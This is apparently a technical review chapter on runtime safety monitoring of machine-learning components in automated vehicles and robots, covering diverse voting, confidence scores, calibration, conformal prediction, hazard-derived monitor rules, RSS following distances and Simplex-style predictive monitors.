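Theory gives a good reason to mix methods. If method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), both fail on a random input with probability E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance is small if the inputs that are hard for A are not especially hard for B. If those inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and concludes that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely.

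Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two ways of adding diversity in a driving simulator. They counted the errors that voting cannot correct because all versions share them, meaning objects that every version misses and false objects that every version reports. One detector with one camera was wrong on 19% of the objects in an average image. Running the same detector on five cameras reduced the shared errors to 9.7%, and running five different detectors on one camera reduced them to 4.4%. The choice of detectors also mattered, since two closely related ones from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, while two with different architectures shared errors on 7%.

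So diversity helped considerably, though five independent detectors as error-prone as the first would all be wrong on only about 0.03% of objects. Voting also achieved little of the possible improvement. On a standard score for detection quality from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. A vote among four detectors reached 0.609, but adding a fifth lowered it to 0.559. With five cameras, the same voting rule lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.374. The side cameras could not see everything that the centre camera saw, and Nagao and Machida scored all of them against the centre view.

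Changing the architecture or the training data alone has had mixed results. In Doran and Reif's test, replacing one of the convolutional networks with a fully connected one barely changed the number of shared errors. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the data and added their scores. The pair was right on 99.57% of the images, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the data. For language models, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors, but that this "buys little". The paper also tested small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Comparing two of them exposed only about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

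Different types of sensors are the most likely to fail independently, because different physical effects disturb them. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that this independence holds for isolated weather and lighting conditions, but warns that it can break down for other faults. For example, if the calibration between sensors is off, objects appear in the wrong place while each sensor still seems to work normally. The driving-simulator figures do not show whether different types of sensors fail independently, because all five detectors used ordinary camera images.

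Diverse channels also disagree more often about things that do not matter. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that many harmless differences between unlike perception systems can trigger the backup and stop the car. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car on its own in some conditions, limits this by voting on danger instead of labels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how the system computes a safety constraint separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. A false alarm from one channel therefore does not stop the car. With three channels, the system can still switch if one misses an overturned truck, but not if two miss it.

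## Why a wrong output can carry high confidence

A confidence check could in principle catch errors that pass a vote. If three networks all miss an overturned truck but have low confidence scores, the system can reject their answer and switch to the backup. This works only if confidence tends to be lower when the networks are wrong, and none of the usual ways of computing confidence ensures that.

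### What a softmax score measures

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the raw scores z₁ to zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

The largest softmax output usually serves as the confidence score. Suppose a network gives "clear road" a raw score of 6, "vehicle" 2 and "pedestrian" 1. The exponentials of these scores are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives softmax outputs of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, so the network reports a clear road with a confidence of 0.976.

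The softmax result depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 also give 0.976, although every label now has a much lower score. If a picture of an overturned truck lacks the features the network associates with vehicles, the vehicle score stays far below the "clear road" score, and confidence in "clear road" is high. Ferreira and colleagues describe the softmax as a way of normalising scores that was never designed to give meaningful probabilities. One alternative, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax's denominator. It is 6.0 for the first set of scores and −4.0 for the second, so it reflects the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards.

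Inputs far from the training data can make the problem worse. Many networks are piecewise linear, so if an input keeps changing in one direction, each raw score eventually follows a straight line. The gap between the top two scores then usually keeps growing, and the top softmax probability approaches 1. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as one reason classifiers need separate checks.

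### What calibration promises

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 99% of its outputs with 99% confidence should be correct. A calibrated network that makes ten such outputs a second makes 36,000 an hour, and about 360 of them are wrong.

Calibration does not determine when those errors occur. Camera frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a network that misreads one frame is likely to misread the next. The 360 errors could occur as 18 runs of 20, each lasting two seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres. If the errors were independent, the probability of 20 wrong outputs in a row would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

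Calibration also doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong. The network in the earlier voting example errs on about 1% of all inputs but on 90% of the hard ones. It would be almost perfectly calibrated if it reported 99% confidence on every input, including the hard ones.

Engineers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the 0.976 in the example to 0.82. When a network chooses between two labels, scaling doesn't change how its outputs rank by confidence, so a confidence threshold separates correct outputs from wrong ones no better than before.

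### Ensemble spread and conformal prediction

Another way to measure doubt is to train several networks and see how much their outputs differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's doubt into two parts:

doubt of the averaged output = spread between the networks + average doubt of each network

Here the doubt of an output is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, and the spread is the variance of the probabilities across the networks, summed over the labels. If three networks each give "clear road" 0.98 and "obstacle" 0.02, the spread is zero and the total doubt is 0.04. If one of them reverses its probabilities, the spread is 0.41 and the total doubt rises to 0.45. The spread detects disagreement but does not guarantee correctness, because it is also zero when all the networks make the same mistake with the same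 confidence.

The outputs of an ensemble's networks tend to spread more on unfamiliar data, but Abe and colleagues found that this was almost entirely because the individual networks were more uncertain. In 13 ensembles of image classifiers, they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty, and the spread differed by at most a few percentage points. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that training the networks to disagree makes ensembles of large networks worse, because most of their outputs are confident and correct, and the training disturbs those too.

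Conformal prediction does guarantee that the set of labels it returns contains the correct one with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled images that the network has not trained on and wants 99% coverage. For each image, the engineer computes 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label, and takes the 990th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.97, the system keeps every label with a softmax score of at least 0.03 on each new image. A new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 1,000, so the probability that it lands among the ten highest values, where the set would miss the correct label, is at most 1%.

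The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New weather breaks this condition, and so does a video in which each frame resembles the last. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all images, so the overturned truck can belong to the 1% for which the set is allowed to omit the correct label. With the scores from the softmax example, "vehicle" gets 0.018, which is below the cut-off, so the set contains only "clear road" and the system receives a single label with no sign of doubt.

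### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data, without using the network's confidence. Some detectors compare basic properties of the image, such as brightness. Others raise an alarm if values inside the network fall outside the range recorded during training. These methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but they don't guarantee that the network's output for a familiar input is right.

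Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal. Their first objection is that nobody can define exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar. When they brightened small photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The images had clearly changed after the first step, but the network still got about four out of five right, so a detector that rejected them all would mostly discard correct outputs.

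Their second objection is that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. To measure the effect, they simulated a perfect detector that rejected every unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input and accepted everything else. They ran it in 54 tests that combined two network designs with 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. In most tests the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse on altered images than on new kinds of object. Unfamiliar images made up a large part of these test sets. They would probably be rarer in ordinary operation, so a larger share of the errors would fall on familiar inputs.

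Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches and how many correct ones it rejects. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can be judged this way too, but when the researchers compared six detectors, the results differed depending on whether they scored the detection of wrong outputs or of unfamiliar inputs. The aim of catching wrong outputs also affects how to build a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns what is normal from all 50,000 learns to accept those errors. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught by one type of monitor from 75% to 77%, without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

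### How many errors the checks catch

Researchers have combined these signals in many ways. SelfChecker, from 2021, compared a network's final answer with the evidence in its inner layers, and an assurance monitor from 2020 used conformal prediction to flag doubtful classifications. Khokhar and colleagues group such methods as fail-controlled classifiers, which are classifiers with added components that can reject an output. Rejecting a wrong answer turns it into a missing one, which the rest of the system can handle more easily.

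They described nine designs and tested seven, leaving out watchdog timers and classifiers with built-in self-checks. The simplest design rejects any output with a confidence below 0.8. Others check the input with a second classifier, combine both checks, or try several classifiers in turn until one is confident enough. The rest use voting, weighted voting, or another classifier that learns how to combine the answers.

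In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned limits. Another checked for unusual brightness, colour saturation and texture, and a third checked for unusual values inside the network. The table gives results from both studies as shares of all outputs, except in the last column, which gives the share of accepted outputs that were wrong.

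| Classifier and check | Wrong before the check | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on network intrusions, threshold of 0.8 | 12.3% | 12.3% | About 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Logistic regression on network intrusions, threshold of 0.8 | 24.5% | 1.7% | 39.3% | 4.5% |
| Random forest on network intrusions, input check and threshold | 12.3% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
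| Random forest on equipment leaks, input check | 12.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| DenseNet (a neural network) on photographs, threshold of 0.8 | At least 18.1% | 5.1% | At least 16.5% | 7.6% |
| Runway detector, three monitors | 20.2% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 was useless for the random forest, which was nearly always more than 80% confident, whether right or wrong. The same threshold discarded more than half of the logistic regression's correct outputs. These classifiers are not neural networks, but with any classifier, a confidence threshold works only if wrong outputs have lower scores than correct ones.

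The near-perfect result on equipment leaks came from an unusually easy case. Khokhar and colleagues had removed one type of leak from the training data, and those examples made up 12% of the test data, almost the same as the classifier's error rate. Nearly every error therefore probably came from an unfamiliar input, and the input check rejected all unfamiliar inputs. The photographs were harder. The threshold lowered DenseNet's error rate considerably but also rejected many correct outputs. It still accepted about 68% of the altered flower pictures and 74% of the altered food pictures, though the network may have classified some of these correctly.

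For the runway detector, the monitors removed about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 12.0% wrong instead of 10.5%. The detector already discarded any box with a confidence below 0.695, yet 13% of the remaining boxes still didn't match the runway closely enough under a strict standard. Unfamiliar inputs are also a poor target for a monitor. With mild noise added, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor for unusual images rejected practically all of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. They scored each image separately, so their figures do not show how long a run of undetected errors would last during a landing.

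A different approach is to change the input slightly and check whether the predicted label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes, including small rotations, blur and noise. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On clean images, plain softmax confidence did better than the consistency check in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, the consistency check's result was 0.057 lower on average, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

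The mathematics explains why. Let γ be the gap between the two highest raw scores, and ‖Δ‖ the size of the change in all the raw scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With the raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 from the softmax example, the gap is 4, so the scores have to move by at least 2.8 before the label can change. A wide gap makes a wrong label as hard to change as a right one. Kalita and Singh also used conformal prediction to certify from the gap alone that mild changes would not flip a label, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs. It only guarantees stability, though, and the models they trained on retinal scans made many errors that were perfectly stable. Consistency did add information on noisy images, where the softmax score was misleading, but not under other kinds of change.

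Newer models still make errors with high confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a text contains made-up claims. For most of the specialised models, 10% to 30% of errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so all of these would pass a threshold of 0.9.

### Correctness and harm

Even a perfect measure of correctness would not measure safety. Suppose a network labels a van ahead as a truck. The error is harmless if the car keeps the same distance from either, but a perfect confidence check would still reject the output. The same check would accept the Waymo car's detection of possible flood water in San Antonio, because the detection was correct, even though the car then drove into the water.

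The harm from an error also depends on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an automated car in which errors by the obstacle detector were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest using a hazard analysis to find the situations where errors matter and building monitors for them, but note that nobody had yet tried this for monitors of machine learning.

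The most likely label may also be the wrong basis for a command. If a network gives "clear road" 0.8 and "child" 0.2, the road is probably clear, but a driver who knew there was a one-in-five chance of a child ahead would still brake. How small that chance must be for the car to continue depends on its speed and what it might hit, so no single confidence threshold suits every situation.

### Adding a confidence check to voting

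A confidence check helps a vote only if at least some of the networks report lower confidence on the inputs that most of them get wrong. In the voting example, a majority of three networks was wrong on 0.97% of inputs, almost all of them hard. If each network reports 99% confidence on every input, a 95% threshold rejects none of those errors. This can happen even when the networks are well calibrated and the voter works as designed.

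There is some evidence that different networks make confident errors on the same images. On the photographs in Khokhar and colleagues' tests, 5.1% of DenseNet's outputs and 6.5% of those of a second network, Inception, were wrong but passed the 0.8 threshold. Both networks were wrong and above the threshold on about 4% of the images, so Inception also made a confident error on roughly four out of five of the images where DenseNet did. Independent errors would coincide on about 0.3% of the images. The figures are averages over three sets of images, and a very uneven spread of errors between the sets could raise the expected overlap to about 1%, but not to 4%.

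The overlap may be smaller without an attacker, because some of the test images had been altered to fool networks, and such alterations often fool more than one network. The count also includes cases where the two networks chose different wrong labels, which a vote would catch. Voting among classifiers that already had their own checks left the fewest errors of all the designs tested, so combining the two methods can be worthwhile.

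A small test of language models is consistent with the overlap in the photographs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions. When both gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was about 0.85 for one and 0.78 for the other. There were only 12 questions that both got wrong, and they did not choose the same wrong answer significantly more often than expected by chance.

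## Turning "unsafe" into a condition a monitor can check

Voting and confidence checks examine the networks' outputs. A monitor that checks the machine's state instead needs "unsafe" defined in quantities that sensors can measure and a computer can compare many times a second. The rule "the car must not hit a person" is not enough, because it is broken only when the accident happens, and the monitor has to react while braking can still prevent it.

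### From a hazard to a rule

*SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for deriving a monitor's rules from a hazard analysis. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate it with a mobile robot in a factory. The analysis produces an objective in words: the robot must not collide with a human. The monitor's rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The objective is easy to translate into this rule because the laser measures almost exactly the quantity the objective depends on.

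*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) applies the method to a robot that drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights. The hazard analysis, called HAZOP-UML, combines each step of the robot's mission with guide words such as "no" and "other than". For example, combining "other than" with the step where the operator loads a map gives the case where the operator loads the wrong map, which could send the robot through a prohibited zone. The resulting recommendation is to mark the zone so that the robot can detect it even with the wrong map, and to monitor the robot's distance to it.

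The robot's mission gave 1,623 such combinations, which reduced to ten serious hazards. Masson assigned only four of them to the monitor. Rules for the people running the airport and the robot addressed five, and the mechanical design addressed one. The table shows three of the monitor's four hazards.

| Hazard | Rule | What the monitor measures | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous speed | Stay below a maximum speed | Speed | Brake |
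| Robot enters an unauthorised zone | Stay out of prohibited zones | Distance to the zone, and whether the robot is moving | Full stop |
| Nobody can clear the runway for an emergency landing | Do not move without working communication | Time since contact was lost, and whether the robot is moving | Full stop |

The original plan for the runway rule was to have the robot drive itself off the runway, but that would have required trustworthy navigation, batteries, sensors and motors. Masson settled for ensuring that the operator always knows where the robot is and can fetch it, which requires working communication. A monitor can check the final rule with only a timer and a speed reading, but the rule doesn't guarantee a clear runway, because the operator may not get there in time.

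No fixed procedure exists for this kind of translation, and Masson leaves it to the engineer's expertise. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) also names the need for expertise as the main limitation of the hazard analysis. If the engineers overlook a hazard, the monitor has no rule for it.

A monitor could satisfy all the rules in the table by never letting the robot move. Machin and colleagues therefore require, by default, that the robot can still get from any harmless state to any other. Their software then searches for rules that meet both requirements. It found none for the prohibited zone, because a robot that makes a full stop near the zone cannot leave again. The obvious rule, to stop near the zone, was acceptable only without the extra requirement. According to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a page by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory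 behind the method, this requirement is often why the search fails.

### Why the monitor has to act early

The harm-free set contains the states in which no harm has happened yet. The recoverable set is the smaller part of it from which the backup controller can still prevent harm. The enforced set is smaller still and lies inside the recoverable set. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge only while the system stays in the enforced set.

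For a car approaching an overturned truck, the harm-free set contains every state in which the distance d to the truck is greater than zero. The recoverable set depends on what the backup can do. Suppose it brakes in a straight line with deceleration a, and the brakes take effect τ seconds after the monitor decides to switch. At speed v, the car travels vτ during the delay. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The car can stop in time if

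d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres.

A monitor that triggers only at the edge of the harm-free set reacts when the car touches the truck. Reacting at 30 metres is also too late. The car travels 6 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 24 metres and hits the truck at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 24), or 10.6 metres per second.

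Even 39.3 metres includes no margin for the delay between checks or for sensor error. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres past the boundary before the next check. The margin must also include 1 metre for a distance sensor that reads up to 1 metre too high, and 1.8 metres for a speedometer that reads 0.5 metres per second too low. The monitor should therefore switch at about 44 metres. Masson also sets the margin from a worst-case analysis of the robot's motion and the monitor's detection and reaction times.

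A margin protects only against the errors the engineers included in it. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop, so a monitor that switches at 44 metres acts too late to prevent a crash.

The recoverable set also depends on the backup. A backup that can steer into a free lane may avoid the truck from a shorter distance than one that can only brake, but it is harder to verify and must establish that the lane is free. For more complicated machines, engineers need algorithms to compute the set. If they cannot compute it, they can use a safety envelope, meaning simple limits on quantities such as speed and distance.

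Driver-assistance systems often use fixed rules of thumb for this, such as keeping two seconds behind the car ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that such rules can be too cautious or too optimistic. If the obstacle is stationary, a two-second gap at 20 metres per second is 40 metres, just over the 39.3 metres the car needs to stop. At 10 metres per second the gap is 20 metres and the car needs about 11. At 30 metres per second the gap is 60 metres and the car needs 84, so the envelope extends outside the recoverable set and does not protect the car there.

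### A moving vehicle ahead

If the obstacle is another car, it also travels some distance while braking, so the car behind can follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, worked out the distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It is part of a set of rules that they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS):

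d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout the response time and then brakes at only b_min. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the braking formula for the truck.

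Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a_acc, b_min and b_max. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the rear car covers 6.1 metres while responding and 53.0 while braking, and the front car needs 25.0 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 34.1 metres. If the front car were stationary, the minimum gap would be 59.1 metres.

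The proof that this gap is enough relies on b_min being smaller than b_max. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula only has to account for those two moments.

Hasuo explains that RSS turns a question about the future into a condition on present values. Each rule pairs a condition with a response, and a proof shows that the response avoids a collision if it starts while the condition holds. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor can check the condition and the backup can carry out the response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on this arrangement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving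 towards each other.

Traffic usually involves more than two cars, and separate rules can conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that must both brake because the car ahead is too close and speed up because the car behind is too close. RSS avoids this conflict because it never requires a car to speed up for the one behind. The car calculates the maximum acceleration that each neighbouring vehicle allows and obeys the lowest limit.

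### Assumptions and objections

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a collision, provided that other road users behave reasonably, for example by not cutting in recklessly and not braking harder than b_max. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* takes this standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care towards others. The meaning of that duty changes with social norms and court decisions.

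Choosing the numbers therefore involves a judgement about acceptable risk. A higher b_max covers more of the cars on the road but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. The Mobileye researchers want regulators to set the values.

The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the approach, Koopman and colleagues, who had funding from Mobileye's owner, Intel, and included an Intel employee, Weast. They found that the formula can miss a collision if the rear car has the better brakes, a case the proof excludes. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 4. If the rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula gives a minimum gap of 15.3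 metres. The rear car would stop sooner, but 3.1 seconds after the front car starts braking, it would have gained 18.9 metres, more than the gap, so the cars would already have collided. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula by also checking the gap when the two speeds are equal.

Uncertainty about the inputs is harder to fix. The rear car cannot measure the front car's brakes, and its own braking depends on tyres, slope, brake temperature and the strip of road under its wheels. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated a minimum gap of 40.5 metres in one case where both cars braked well. With the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, the gap rose to about 695 metres. Across all the combinations they considered, it ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep too large a gap to be practical on a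 dry road.

One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry highway or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. The car then estimates which region it is in, so the rule can be less cautious in good conditions. The guarantee holds only if that estimate is right, and the estimate is probabilistic.

Hasuo adds that engineers have to write and prove RSS rules for one traffic scenario at a time, and the number of scenarios is huge. In a Simplex system, an incomplete set of rules still protects the car in the scenarios it covers, but the main controller drives without this protection in the rest. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the car.

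### What the sensors can distinguish

All these formulas need the distance to an object in the car's path. A distance sensor can measure it without identifying the object, and repeated measurements show how fast the gap is closing. A monitor can therefore distinguish a moving truck from a stationary one without a neural network. Monitoring becomes difficult when the right response depends on what the object is.

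Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell them apart, so a monitor that relies on it has to stop the car for both, which makes the car much less useful. A camera image contains the information, but finding pedestrians in raw pixels takes a neural network, so the monitor would depend on the same kind of untrusted perception it was supposed to guard against.

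The same problem arises with people beside the road. The car takes 3.6 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than 5 metres in that time. To be sure of avoiding everyone, the car would have to brake for any person within 5 metres of its path and up to 39 metres ahead. With only a simple distance sensor, it would also have to brake for lamp posts, because it couldn't distinguish them from people.

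Ignoring everything outside the path is also dangerous. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first placed the woman partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away. If a monitor had reacted only then, with the delay and braking from the truck example, the car would have been going about half as fast when it reached her. That might have saved her life, but it would not have stopped the car in time.

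Human drivers use context to choose between these extremes. Koopman and colleagues note that traffic would stop if cars assumed every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out. They suggest that an automated car should be less cautious in the middle of the night and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. Both rules are sensible, but the second depends on the car recognising the ball.

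Some designers accept networks in the safety function. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues give guidance on using convolutional neural networks and ordinary cameras to measure the distance between a factory robot and a worker. The safety rule is as simple as with a laser, but its input can contain any error the network makes. A larger margin can make up for a half-metre error in the worker's position, but not for a failure to detect the worker at all.

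### Whether checking is easier than driving

Biondi and colleagues are optimistic about monitors because detecting a faulty command may be easier than computing a correct one. This would also explain why a car still needs its neural networks even if a monitor can recognise safe behaviour. The monitor could itself be a small neural network, they suggest, provided that engineers can verify it formally or test it almost completely.

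Their answer is convincing for braking, because the monitor needs only a speed, a distance and one comparison. At 100 metres from the truck, it can accept a command to accelerate, hold speed or change lanes without working out which is best. It cannot choose a route or merge into traffic, and the backup can only stop the car, so together they could keep a car safe but could not drive it to a destination.

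A monitor is harder to build when harm depends on what a signal means. A rule based on speed and distance would not have stopped the Waymo cars that passed school buses. To stop them, a monitor would have to recognise a school bus, flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. This is easier than driving through a city, but it requires much of the visual perception that the main controller needs.

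Harm that appears only later can be just as hard to check. One of the airport robot's ten hazards was that it might not verify the runway lights correctly, and Masson left this hazard to an operating rule. The robot can record the wrong brightness while driving at the right speed in the right place, and the danger may come hours later, when an aircraft lands. Delay alone does not rule out a monitor, though. A morphine pump can keep a running total of recent doses and stop at a limit, even though an overdose takes time to develop. The runway lights have no such total to track, and the only direct way to check a reading is to measure the light again.

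## Predicting what an output will do to the controlled system

How early a safety monitor can act depends on what it examines. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes between checking an AI component's outputs and checking the state of the system the component controls.

An output check compares each command with a rule before the command takes effect, so a bad command does no damage. The rule also blocks good commands that its designers did not foresee, and Winther and Fredriksen conclude that "the smartness of the AI is limited by the monitor". For example, a car that must brake whenever an obstacle is within 60 metres cannot change lanes to pass an overturned truck, even when the next lane is free.

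A state check lets commands through and measures their effect. This gives the network the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment, but it may leave too little time to switch controllers. A tank of liquid that warms by one degree a minute leaves plenty of time, but a balancing pole can, in a fraction of a second, fall too far to recover. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat how fast the system can change state as the key question. They worry less where a separate safety function exists, such as the trip system of a nuclear reactor, because a late switch then causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than an accident.

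### The one-step test

Prediction combines the two checks. The monitor takes the proposed command, uses a model to compute the state it would lead to, and tests that state. If x is the present state, u the command and w any disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch, the model gives

next state = F(x, u, w)

The monitor accepts u only if the next state lies in the recoverable set under every disturbance the engineers allow for. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) call such a u a recoverable command in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

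Suppose the car is 40 metres from the truck and the network commands it to hold 20 metres per second. The car needs 39.3 metres to stop, including the brake delay, so its present state is recoverable. After 0.1 seconds at the same speed, the gap would be 38 metres, and the car would still need 39.3. The monitor must therefore reject the command and brake now, while the car can still stop before the truck.

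Whether the monitor should trigger the backup depends on the network's command as well as the car's position. If the network is already braking at 6 metres per second squared when the car is 40 metres away at the same speed, then after 0.1 seconds the car will be travelling at 19.4 metres per second. The gap will be 38.0 metres and the stopping distance 37.2 metres, so the monitor can leave the network in control. A fixed margin of 2 metres for the delay between checks would have triggered the backup in both cases.

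Predicting one step ahead is enough because the monitor repeats the test on the next pass, and the backup can still take over then from any recoverable state. This depends on an accurate measurement of the current state, an accurate model and a correct recoverable set. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the set and allow for model errors.

### Ellipsoids and the balancing pendulum

The cheapest method compresses the whole state into one number. Suppose a pole's state consists of its lean θ in degrees and its rate of lean ω in degrees per second, and engineers have established that the backup can recover whenever

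V = (θ/10)² + (ω/50)² < 1

A lean of 6 degrees at 30 degrees per second gives V = 0.72, which is recoverable. A lean of 8 degrees at 40 degrees per second gives V = 1.28, which is outside the recoverable region, even though the lean is within its limit of 10 degrees and the speed is within its limit of 50 degrees per second. The states with V < 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more variables. The general form of V is xᵀPx, where the matrix P contains the weights. P usually includes terms that combine variables, because a pole leaning to the right is harder to recover if it is moving right than if it is swinging back.

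V is a Lyapunov function if it keeps falling whenever the backup is in control. A state that starts inside the ellipsoid then stays inside. If the system under the backup follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, engineers can find P by solving

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for a chosen Q that makes xᵀQx positive for every state except x = 0. V then changes at the rate −xᵀQx, which is always negative away from the balance point. The guarantee is a proof for the model, and the check takes a few multiplications. Most machines are only approximately linear, though, and an ellipsoid is a poor fit for an irregular recoverable set, so the method usually leaves out many states from which the backup could recover.

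Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid to protect a Furuta pendulum, a standard test machine in control engineering. A motor turns a horizontal arm with a freely swinging rod at its end. The controller has to keep the rod upright by moving the arm. The state consists of the angles and speeds of the arm and rod, and the command is the motor voltage.

The network has four inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output, for a total of 769 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation, using 50 networks in each of 250 generations. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps of 4 milliseconds and ended early if the rod leaned more than 20 degrees or the arm moved more than 45 degrees from its starting point. The reward favoured long runs and low voltages. Training included random pushes so that the network would learn to withstand small ones.

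The backup is a standard linear controller, which multiplies each state error by a fixed number and adds the results. The monitor switches from the network to the backup when xᵀPx reaches 1, and returns control to the network when the value falls below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues chose the 0.1 threshold by experiment.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. Computing xᵀPx took less than 0.4 microseconds. The network ran under Linux on an isolated part of the same chip, and sending it the state and getting a command back took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds over 10,000 measurements. The slowest round trip met the 4-millisecond limit by only 0.024 milliseconds, and a longer test might well find a slower one. The monitor provides some protection against late commands because it also checks whether a fresh command has arrived.

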